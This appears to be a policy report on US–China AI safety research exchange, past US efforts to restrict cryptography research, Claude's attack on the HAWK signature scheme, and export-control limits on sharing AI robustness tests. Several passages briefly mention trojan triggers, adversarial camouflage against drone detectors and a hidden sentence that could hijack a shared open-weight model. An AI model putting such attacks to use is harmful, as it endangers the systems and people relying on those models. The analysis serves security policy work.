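China is also a smaller research partner for the United States than its size would predict. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compared nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 with random networks in which each country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers. Joint papers and citations between the two countries grew after 2000 but, measured in standard deviations, fell further and further below what the random networks predicted.

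Citations are also lopsided. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, examined 39 million papers from all fields between 2000 and 2022. They found that China's tendency to cite American research far exceeded the reverse, and that the United States showed "almost no tendency to cite Chinese research". Americans do still cite Chinese papers, since the study measured a preference and tried to adjust for distance and for how much each city's research attracts citations in general. The finding may be out of date for AI, where Chinese work has improved quickly.

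None of these figures can measure the effects of the American restrictions of 2026. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that co-authorship reflects policy indirectly and only after a publication lag. Two researchers who stopped working together this summer may still publish a joint paper next year.

Some Chinese knowledge reaches Americans without appearing in citations. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research, lists 14 steering committee members. Five work at Chinese institutions, and they serve alongside Americans such as Stuart Russell and Dawn Song. Senior researchers from both countries have also met five times since October 2023 in the International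 Dialogues on AI Safety, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. These contacts show that Americans notice Chinese work, but it is much harder to establish whether they change any American model or test as a result.

### Why Americans read less than they could

Now that an AI model can translate a Chinese paper in seconds, learning that the paper exists is harder for an analyst than reading it. In January 2026 a popular Chinese account summarised an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive the day after it came out, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). English readers, by contrast, often depend on a few enthusiasts to find Chinese work. Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter alongside a job as a university professor, covered CAICT's safety evaluations for 2026 in *ChinAI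 #351* because subscribers had picked the topic.

Translation doesn't help with papers in Chinese databases that restrict foreign access. If Chinese officials gave their American counterparts the ten most useful Chinese-language papers on testing AI, the gift could be significant even if all ten were already public in China.

American rules allow people to read Chinese research but discourage the contact through which they find out what is worth reading. Universities also ask academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and research topics against lists of controlled technology, as Bucknall and colleagues describe. The 2026 funding bans further discourage contact and are likely to affect many Chinese safety researchers, since most of the key groups Concordia lists are at universities.

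Distrust of Chinese test results is partly justified. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between those of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. CAISI put GLM-5.2 significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. But CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests, in science and mathematics, so it would have been wrong to dismiss all of the company's figures. Checking results is easy when the model is free to download, but checking a Chinese trial of a physical system would require rebuilding the trial.

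### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. Its notice linked to a Treasury database that covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. The database listed dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk (The Wire China, *The AI Science Separation*, 2026).

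The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange". It stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and redirected the money to conferences in China (StratNews Global's *China Science Body Boycotts Top AI Conference*). China's national computing and automation societies urged their members not to submit papers (The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026)).

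NeurIPS reversed the policy after four days and apologised, saying it had meant to apply only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. Some Chinese scientists still turned down invitations to help oversee peer review, according to The Wire China. Their absence matters for robustness research because a reviewer who knows how to break a defence can stop a bad one from being published. A Chinese group may still publish its paper at a domestic conference, but fewer Americans will hear the talk or question the speaker.

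### What each side would lose

If the exchange stopped completely, the United States would lose its safety researchers' largest foreign partner and much of its view into Chinese AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the second loss. It covers a July 2026 test of Moonshot's model and appeared before the planned release of the weights. Because of how the model was hosted, the testers ran only some of their hacking tests. They found that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, American testers would often have to work under similar or tighter limits. Concordia AI judged in October that China's new export controls on AI do not mean the end of open-weight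 releases.

China would lose American co-authors, foreign critics and CAISI's free test reports. It would keep the American papers unless the United States stopped publishing them to everyone. Some knowledge would also still travel through other countries. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Canada and Japan, among others, had been building closer research ties with both sides.

Counting papers doesn't show which country gains more from the other's research, because losing access to a paper nobody reads is no loss. Suppose Americans lost access to 9,000 Chinese papers and Chinese researchers lost access to 6,000 American ones. If Americans had been using one in 50 of those papers and Chinese researchers one in five, Americans would lose 180 useful papers and Chinese researchers 1,200. These shares are invented, but they show that a country can lose access to fewer papers and still lose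 far more that it uses. Americans would also lose the chance to start reading the other 8,820.

Papers also differ in value. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of producing a new output. This made much deeper networks practical to train, and Bucknall and colleagues credit it with greatly advancing the frontier of deep learning, but it counts as only one paper. The laboratory was in China and belonged to an American company, so it is also unclear which country should count the paper as a gain from the other.

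## What happened when the US government tried to restrict cryptography research

Nobody has yet tried to stop Americans from publishing on AI robustness, so any estimate of the harm this would do is a guess. The closest precedent is cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. Starting in the 1970s, the US government tried several times to slow or screen open research in that field, and it began trying again in 2026.

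The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects secret American ones, was behind most of these efforts. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography. Before then, two people who wanted to write in code first had to share a secret key, perhaps by courier. The new method let them agree on a key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent each other.

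A small example uses two public numbers, 5 and 23. Anna secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. Boris secretly picks 3, does the same and sends 10. Anna then raises 10 to the 7th power, Boris raises 17 to the 3rd, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which is their key. An eavesdropper would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long. Foreign ministries could also read the paper and use the method, which was a problem for the National Security Agency because it intercepted their messages.

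### A letter, two patents and two grants

In 1977 the IEEE, an engineering society, scheduled a symposium with several papers on the new methods. Before the symposium, a letter warned that the speakers and the society might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. The letter's writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but worked for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for the Corson panel. The society went ahead, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

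The government's next attempt had the force of law. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose its principles to anyone but federal agents, with a penalty of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not explain why, how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

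Most secrecy orders attracted no such attention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) puts the number of orders across all fields of technology at 4,100 to 5,100 for most of the 1960s and 1970s, and no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. Many covered work by the government or its contractors, who were used to secrecy. The two withdrawals are therefore good evidence that the government could not easily silence academics and entrepreneurs who went to the newspapers, but not that secrecy orders failed in general.

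The NSA also tried to influence who got research money. In 1975 a researcher who had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and also worked with the NSA told an NSF official, Fred Weingarten, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of the field. He agreed to send them proposals for comment, but refused to accept secret reviews such as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." A year later the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the NSA had not put pressure on the NSF or harassed scientists, although vague rules were creating uncertainty that harmed scholarship. Weingarten's memo about the visit makes it sound more like pressure than the committee's conclusion suggests.

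In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, the best-known public-key system. The NSA thought publishing their results would seriously harm national security and proposed that they apply to it for funding instead. Landau recalls in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the dispute reached the front page of the New York Times that August.

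The NSF funded both men anyway. Adleman's grant came about five months after the NSA's letter, on condition that he let the NSF hold potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to that wording, although it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, about 13 months after the letter.

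### Forty-six papers

Inman originally wanted compulsory review before publication, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories. The American Council on Education instead set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980, with NSF money. Wallerstein says it had nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected a compulsory system, partly because it had not asked for security clearances and so couldn't judge how much the NSA needed secrecy.

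Under a scheme proposed in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any cuts, changes or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Submission and compliance would both be voluntary.

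Davida was the only member who voted against it. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls.

About 46 papers had gone through the procedure by the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982. The NSA thought two of them had implications for national security, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Technology's Stories gives 25 papers by 1982, perhaps from a count earlier that year. It also describes a study group of more than 20 people, so Wallerstein, who drew on briefings from Hellman and Rivest at the time, is probably more reliable. Cryptographers then published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a large share of the field's output.

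The scheme was voluntary. But in April 1982, The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982) reported that Inman, by then at the CIA, had twice reminded scientists that compulsory limits might follow.

The review was still running in 1989, when an NSA spokeswoman said the agency approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received, according to the news report *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*. That was close to the early rate of 44 in 46. But the same report was about a paper that the review had failed to hold back. Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work had been on the 1977 programme, had written a paper on new encryption functions for Xerox, and the company would not let him submit it to a journal. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) blamed the NSA, which he said had threatened to stop buying from Xerox. Xerox said it had made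 a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. John Gilmore had a copy of the paper and, unlike Xerox, sold nothing to the NSA. He sent the paper to computers around the network. Merkle said he disagreed with what Gilmore had done, but Gilmore had broken no criminal law and Xerox decided not to sue.

The scheme probably lasted because it required so little of researchers. It covered only papers that researchers were willing to show the NSA, which the agency recognised as a weakness. The agency's main fear was that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while the journal and the NSA were reviewing it at the same time.

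### What the two sides wanted to protect

According to Wallerstein, the government worried that foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, or notice that their existing codes were weak. It also worried that published work might help someone break American codes, which it could not replace quickly. Some American encryption machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last through 2030.

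Officials feared documents more than products. In 1950, a Navy patent lawyer explained to Congress that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's best hull paint and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time, but a patent application for the paint was "a book which tells the complete story."

Scientists had several answers. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that a committee distinguished between informing the NSA about a paper and letting it delay publication. The agency could take legal action to stop publication. The article added that atomic scientists had stopped publishing on their own as war approached, before the government saw the danger, and that cryptology had no such urgency in 1981.

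Another objection was that officials could apply the rule to almost anything. An editor of the journal *Cryptologia* wrote that so many code systems were in use that the NSA could justify classifying nearly any idea by pointing to a related one. He said the agency had once classified a paper that had circulated worldwide for 30 years.

The strongest reply was that civilians needed good codes too. A 1981 study from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed to electronic payments, trade secrets and confidential records. Wallerstein argues that strong civilian encryption also helped national security, since it defended against foreign agents who might cause economic chaos by altering financial data. The NSA's two jobs conflicted here, because the codes that would protect American banks would also protect foreign governments from its eavesdropping. Critics such as Banisar,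 in *Stopping Science*, have said the aim all along was to preserve the NSA's ability to listen in.

### What the spread of encryption proves

The government tried again in the 1990s, with controls on the use and export of strong encryption, and ultimately failed. This is convincing evidence that a government can't keep a useful method from the public once universities in several countries understand it. Success would also have been very expensive, because so much of the economy came to depend on civilian encryption, which now protects payments, medical records and private messages almost everywhere.

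Publication may still have done harm. The NSA predicted that foreign governments would get codes it could not read, and some presumably did, but how much intelligence the agency lost is secret. The review may also have been useful. If one of the two papers flagged by 1982 contained something dangerous and its author took it out, the review worked, and hardly anyone outside the NSA would know.

The government also never tried very hard to restrict the research. It let the symposium go ahead, dropped both secrecy orders within months and settled for a review that authors could ignore. The history is better evidence that Americans would not put up with strict controls than that research would have spread despite them.

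### HAWK

A digital signature lets a reader check who wrote a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) credits the discovery to researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and cost about $100,000.

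The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in doublings, so a key that took 2^128 steps to break before the attack would take 2^64 steps after it. A computer that managed a trillion steps a second would then need about seven months to break the key, instead of about ten billion billion years.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Publishing the attack exposed no one, because nobody was using HAWK yet, and it kept a weak design from becoming a standard.

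The result was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack like this one runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so its finders can share the code for anyone to run. Anthropic's other result, a faster attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher, took more expert judgement to check. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also argues that there is no better time for AI to become good at finding flaws, because the world is just now replacing its old codes.

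### Who paused

Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in codes that people do use. They told the government, and on 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, codes that should resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used codes.

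Press reports differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic had also stopped the research. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI was holding back such work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a later New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to halt the research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, gives a different account. A Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), went furthest.

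| Account | Who received a request | Who paused |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 3 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Summaries differ |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Axios, by VandeHei, 6 December | "The labs", apparently including Google | Unclear whether all did |
| Reuters, via Geo News, 6 December | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | All three |

In its account of the Times report, Reuters describes pauses in the work, while *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Faisal and Constantin, 2026) mentions only the request. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, one of whom said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. Both said Google had effectively stopped in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement. The accounts would be consistent if the companies had stopped looking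 for new attacks but still tested what each model could do before release, though this is only a guess.

### Clearances and first looks

The NSA is considering tougher rules, according to the two Reuters sources. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant finding first, and companies would have to limit how far their customers could search for flaws in codes. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

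This would go well beyond the 1981 scheme, in which the NSA saw a finished paper at the same time as the journal. It might also be easier to impose. In 1981 the NSA had to persuade a few dozen professors, some of whom enjoyed opposing it. Today much of the strongest work comes from a few companies that want the government's goodwill, as Xerox may have in 1989, so a request may be enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was properly the government's business to decide "who sees what when" for encryption.

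VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, which is a new motive. A pause leaves less to steal, while reviewing papers does nothing to prevent theft.

One Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that China's models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories are looking for the same weaknesses, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. Some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own discoveries if the government classifies the work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expects foreign companies to do the work anyway.

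Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, is more moderate. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should coordinate with the government before disclosing an attack on codes in use, to allow time for repairs. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's health, but the Corson panel argued much the same in 1982. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly in their statement, which is hard to reconcile with the reports that they had stopped.

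Her distinction fits what Anthropic did in 2026. It published the attack on HAWK, which nobody used, and withheld the attack on codes that protect the internet.

### A broken cipher and a fooled drone

The knowledge needed to exploit a flaw in a common cipher may fit into a short program, and the flaw threatens everyone who uses the cipher. Replacing the cipher can take years, and an opponent who recorded earlier messages may still be able to read them afterwards. By contrast, a pattern that fools one drone's detector may have little effect on another's. The owner can retrain the detector in days or weeks, and its failure to spot a tank last year gives no one any further advantage. Testers' knowledge of robustness is spread over thousands of attacks, defences and habits, and much of it protects whoever learns it.

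Prior review would therefore catch less in AI and hold up more research. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that cryptography was unusual because it had few researchers, few dangerous papers and one expert agency to read them. American researchers published about 1,000 papers a year on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. If reviewers objected at the 1982 rate of two in 46, they would hold up about 44 a year. Chinese researchers published about 1,500 a year, which no American reviewer could have held up. Reviewers would also struggle to pick the right 44, because it is harder to tell which attacks on AI work in practice. Anyone can run an attack on a cipher and see whether it recovers the key, but the camouflage that worked well in simulation was much less effective on a real Peugeot.

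Some assurance knowledge does resemble a cipher flaw in being compact. Examples are the yellow diamond that triggers a trojan and the score below which officers may not order a strike. Militaries already keep such details secret. The resemblance may grow if many systems share one model. If Chinese staff offices and American contractors both build on the same open-weight model, one hidden sentence that hijacks it could work against all of them, unless their own changes happened to block it.

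The NSA's warning of 2 December is a useful precedent for a flaw like that. The agency announced that older codes were weaker than people had believed and told everyone what to use instead. A Chinese bank could follow this advice as easily as an American one, so the United States helped its rival protect itself without revealing the attack. But the NSA also alerted Chinese codebreakers that there was a weakness to find, which is presumably why the companies withheld their methods and dates.

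A government could warn about a shared AI model in the same way, but only if the remedy doesn't reveal the attack. Post-quantum codes meet this condition because they rest on different mathematics. But a set of training pictures that teaches a drone to recognise painted turrets would show the paint to anyone who opened it.

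## Whether publication can lawfully carry what governments may not share directly

The NSA's warning about older codes could reach Chinese banks because the agency released it publicly. If an American colonel had given the same advice privately to a Chinese colonel, several other laws might have applied. American export rules mostly do not restrict information that anyone can get. Separate rules control how Americans help foreign militaries, and those can apply even if everything the Americans explain is already in print, so a test procedure that is lawful to publish in a journal can be unlawful to explain to foreign officers in a meeting.

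### Published information and the public domain

Two departments run the main export rules. The Commerce Department's rules cover technology with civilian uses, including most AI research, and some less sensitive military items. The State Department's rules cover weapons and the technical data needed to build, test or operate them. A method for testing any image model against painted vehicles would normally fall under Commerce's rules, but a version adapted to the detector in a particular military drone would probably fall under State's.

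Commerce's exclusion for published material is broad. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations, unclassified technology falls outside the rules once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Open subscriptions, public libraries, open conferences and websites all count. The exclusion also covers manuscripts sent to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers with the intention of making them public, so a professor can email a draft about painted turrets to a reviewer in Shanghai. The rules still control two kinds of published material: some encryption software, and files that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to make a gun.

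The State Department's counterpart is the public-domain rule, *§ 120.34* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which lists eight ways for information to qualify, including bookshops, open subscriptions, libraries, patents and fundamental research at American universities. This rule is narrower in two ways. It covers open conferences only if they take place in the United States, and it has no clause for manuscripts on their way to publication. An author who sent data about a real weapon to the reviewer in Shanghai might therefore be exporting it illegally, even though the same data would be in the public domain once the journal published it.

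Only one of the eight routes, public release "in any form", mentions approval by a government agency. On a plain reading, an engineer who publishes a drone's test data in an open journal has put it in the public domain without needing anyone's approval. The State Department has read its rule more strictly. In 2015 it proposed to state that information released without approval is not in the public domain, and said the rules already required this. Export Law Blog called the proposal a Catch-22, because published information would be exempt from licensing only if its release had been authorised. The text in force in early 2026 has no such clause, but the department's earlier position is still a good reason for an author to seek approval first.

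### When explaining becomes a service

The State Department also controls "defence services". The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* includes in this category helping foreigners to design, test or use a defence article, and training foreign forces through "formal or informal instruction" or "military advice". The definition covers help given in the United States or abroad.

The public-domain rule does not provide an exemption here, because this control covers assistance as well as information. The licensing rules, which Lexaris reproduces, require an American to get approval for such assistance even if it relies entirely on public information. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns the university's academics that the results of fundamental research can become part of a defence service if academics use them to train or aid a foreign military.

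An American company can apply for approval to train the Norwegian air force. The State Department's policy is to refuse such applications for China, according to the text on FindLaw. Congress prohibited arms sales to China after the Tiananmen crackdown (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The president can lift that prohibition by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest, so whether it stays in place is partly a political decision.

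One licence exemption still applies to China. Americans need no licence to export technical data that the responsible agency has approved for public release, and the eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* adds that the data need not have been published yet. Once the Pentagon clears a testing manual, an American can give it to a Chinese officer before it is published. The exemption covers only the manual, not teaching from it. A written directive from the Pentagon would be enough to disclose technical data to most countries, but not to China.

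### What soldiers may show the PLA

A law of October 1999, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, forbids the secretary of defence to authorise contact between the U.S. armed forces and the PLA if it would create a national security risk through "inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve areas. These include surveillance and reconnaissance operations, joint warfighting experiments, military-related technology transfers, restricted information and access to a Defense Department laboratory. The only exception is for search-and-rescue and humanitarian work.

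The law allows officers to talk unless the contact involves exposure to a listed area and that exposure creates a risk. But one of the areas is "other advanced capabilities", which could cover almost any test of military AI, so the law's reach depends largely on how the secretary judges the risk. A Treasury dialogue like the one planned for Shenzhen would fall outside the law if no soldiers took part. It is less clear whether the law covers the Pentagon's civilian officials, because it refers to contacts "by the armed forces".

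Before Congress acted, Chinese officers had broad access to American warships, exercises and even military manuals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*. The discovery of Chinese nuclear espionage then made those visits look reckless. Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that Congress's action had done more lasting damage to relations between the two militaries than anything else.

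### One procedure, four routes

Suppose American researchers write two unclassified versions of a ten-step procedure for measuring how much a painted pattern lowers a drone's detection rate. The procedure explains how to choose the patterns, light and height, how many passes to fly, and when to suspect that a result is due to chance. One version uses ordinary lorries and a free detector such as YOLOv5, while the other is adapted to a military drone's camera and detector.

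| Route | Lorries and a free detector | A military drone's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Journal paper | Lawful under Commerce's published-information rule | In the public domain once printed, but the State Department may say the author needed approval |
| Standards contribution | Usually lawful under Commerce's standards rule | Probably an unlicensed export, unless an agency has cleared the text for release |
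| Talk between officials | The published text needs no licence, but advice to the PLA might, and the 1999 law may apply | The text needs no licence if an agency has cleared it; the same doubts apply to advice |
| Hands-on workshop | Unclear for civilians; a defence service if it trains the PLA | A defence service, which State's policy is to refuse |

The standards rule came out of the American campaign against Huawei. After Commerce put the company on its Entity List in 2019, American firms stopped sharing information in standards committees where listed companies sat. Commerce published the current rule in 2024, after narrower exemptions in 2020 and 2022 did not reassure everyone. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting a listed company might attend (Federal Register, 2024).

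Since July 2024, Commerce's rules have not covered technology that companies release for standards work if it meets two conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*. First, the technology must be lightly controlled, which mostly means that it is either not on the control list or listed only for anti-terrorism reasons, although some cryptography and satellite technology also qualifies. Second, the standard must be published or meant for publication. The lorry procedure would probably meet both conditions.

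Commerce decided that losing American influence over standards threatened national security far more than letting listed companies hear about some low-level technology. A commenter had also told the department that companies shut out of the standards committees might not disclose the security flaws they found. The government has rarely weighed disclosure to a rival's companies and openly chosen to allow it.

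Commerce clearly meant copyrighted standards to count as "published" under the rule, but the wording doesn't quite say so. "Published" normally means that readers may pass the material on freely, and many standards bodies sell their documents and forbid copying. When a commenter pointed this out, Commerce answered that the new rule made it unnecessary to change the definition, even though the new rule relies on the same word.

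The State Department's public-domain rule does not cover standards drafts. If an American delegate put the drone version into a working draft of SC 42, the committee on AI standards, Chinese delegates could read it long before the public. That could be an illegal export even if everyone intended to publish the final text.

The talk between officials is the hardest route to judge. An American official can hand over the printed lorry procedure without an export licence. If she adds that the PLA should ignore step four and double the flights in step seven, she is arguably giving military advice. The State Department's rule for China keeps a few exemptions for transfers by or for the US government, so she might not need the approval that a contractor would, but it is unclear whether those exemptions cover advising the PLA. If the Americans in the room are officers, the secretary of defence also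 has to consider the 1999 law.

The workshop could be two weeks in which American and Chinese testers work with footage of ordinary lorries. If the students are soldiers, the workshop is training for a foreign force, however harmless the footage is. A contractor would need approval from the State Department, whose policy is to refuse it. Government testers might be exempt, but the secretary would still have to decide that the contact was safe. If the students are civilians from a Chinese university, it is doubtful that a lesson on YOLOv5 helps them with any defence article, so the hosts may need no approval. But the hosts may not know who their students are. Someone from the "Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology" would look like a civilian but work for the Rocket Force.

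The workshop would reveal almost nothing about American weapons, yet it is the hardest of the four to arrange lawfully. The defence-service rule treats teaching as valuable in itself. This fits the evidence from lasers and sapphires, where people learned things in the laboratory that they had missed when reading published work.

### The limits of printing

Under Executive Order 13526, classified information stays classified even if someone publishes or otherwise discloses it without authority. If a newspaper prints a leaked find rate for an American drone, a Pentagon tester still may not confirm the figure to a Chinese officer who has read it until an official with the power to declassify it has done so.

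The Pentagon also requires its staff to submit writing on military matters for security review before they publish it, even if it is unclassified, and contracts often put a similar duty on companies. The department may withhold some unclassified technical data from the public while sharing it with approved firms. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withholding of Unclassified Technical Data from Public Disclosure*, an American firm must name a citizen or permanent resident who will receive the data, and must need the data for a government contract or another legitimate business purpose. A tester covered by these rules cannot decide alone to publish the ten steps.

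The other limit is that publication reaches everyone. Washington might want Chinese drones to stop mistaking patrol boats for targets without wanting North Korea to have better drones. It can end a series of meetings if its partner abuses them, but it can't recall a paper. The Pentagon found this out when it took down test reports and a watchdog group reposted them. A government that shares by publishing will therefore have to keep to the lorry version and leave out the details that might help one particular rival most.

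### Bernstein's program

Congress could try to stop journals from publishing what the government may not share directly, by requiring Americans to get a licence before they publish. The First Amendment makes this difficult, because American courts are very suspicious of "prior restraint", which means blocking speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards.

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department classed it as a munition that needed an export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, but lost again. In May 1999 an appeals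 court agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

The decision is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests. The court agreed to rehear the case before more judges, which cancelled the ruling. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final answer. Even the cancelled ruling left room for the government to restrict publication through a licensing system with clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge.

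The reasoning nonetheless applies closely to AI robustness research. An attack on an image model is often a short program that researchers publish so that others can run it, much as Bernstein wanted to do. A rule requiring an official's permission to publish 1,000 American papers a year would probably fail in court for the same reasons. A court order against a single paper describing how to blind a specific fielded drone would be more likely to survive.

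The First Amendment protects a professor's right to publish much more than the Pentagon's. If Congress ordered the Pentagon to stop publishing testing manuals, the Pentagon could hardly claim that the order violated its freedom of speech. Former officials can also be held to agreements that limit what they publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up the profits from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to.

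### Negative guidance to France

Governments have evaded restrictions on sharing before. The Atomic Energy Act tightly restricts what American officials may tell other countries about nuclear weapons. In May 1989 Richard Ullman, a Princeton professor, reported in the journal *Foreign Policy* that the United States had been secretly helping France with its nuclear weapons for years. He first heard of it from senior officials in both countries, according to the Dutch magazine *De Gids* (1989).

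Some of the help was "negative guidance", in which French scientists described what they were doing or planning and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans could say they had not handed over a design, because the French had supplied all the ideas.

Yes-or-no answers can convey a lot. Suppose a Chinese engineer has read twenty papers on defences but doesn't know which method American testers trust. If an American will answer only yes or no, the engineer can ask whether the method is in the first half of the list, then repeat the question with the half that contains it. Five answers are enough to narrow the list from twenty to one.

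Ullman thought the cooperation had strengthened NATO's deterrent but that it "almost certainly has violated U.S. law". The White House confirmed that it had shared some nuclear weapons information with France since 1972 but denied that this was illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. According to WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, American documents declassified later confirm the use of negative guidance and trace the policy to a 1970 decision by President Nixon.

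The precedent shows that officials who badly want to help will look for wording that the law doesn't mention. It is a poor model for dealing with the PLA, because France was an ally and current export rules leave less room for this workaround. The State Department requires a licence for oral or visual disclosure of technical data by any means. Telling a Chinese military engineer not to bother with a particular approach also sounds very much like military advice.

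### Policy choice or evasion

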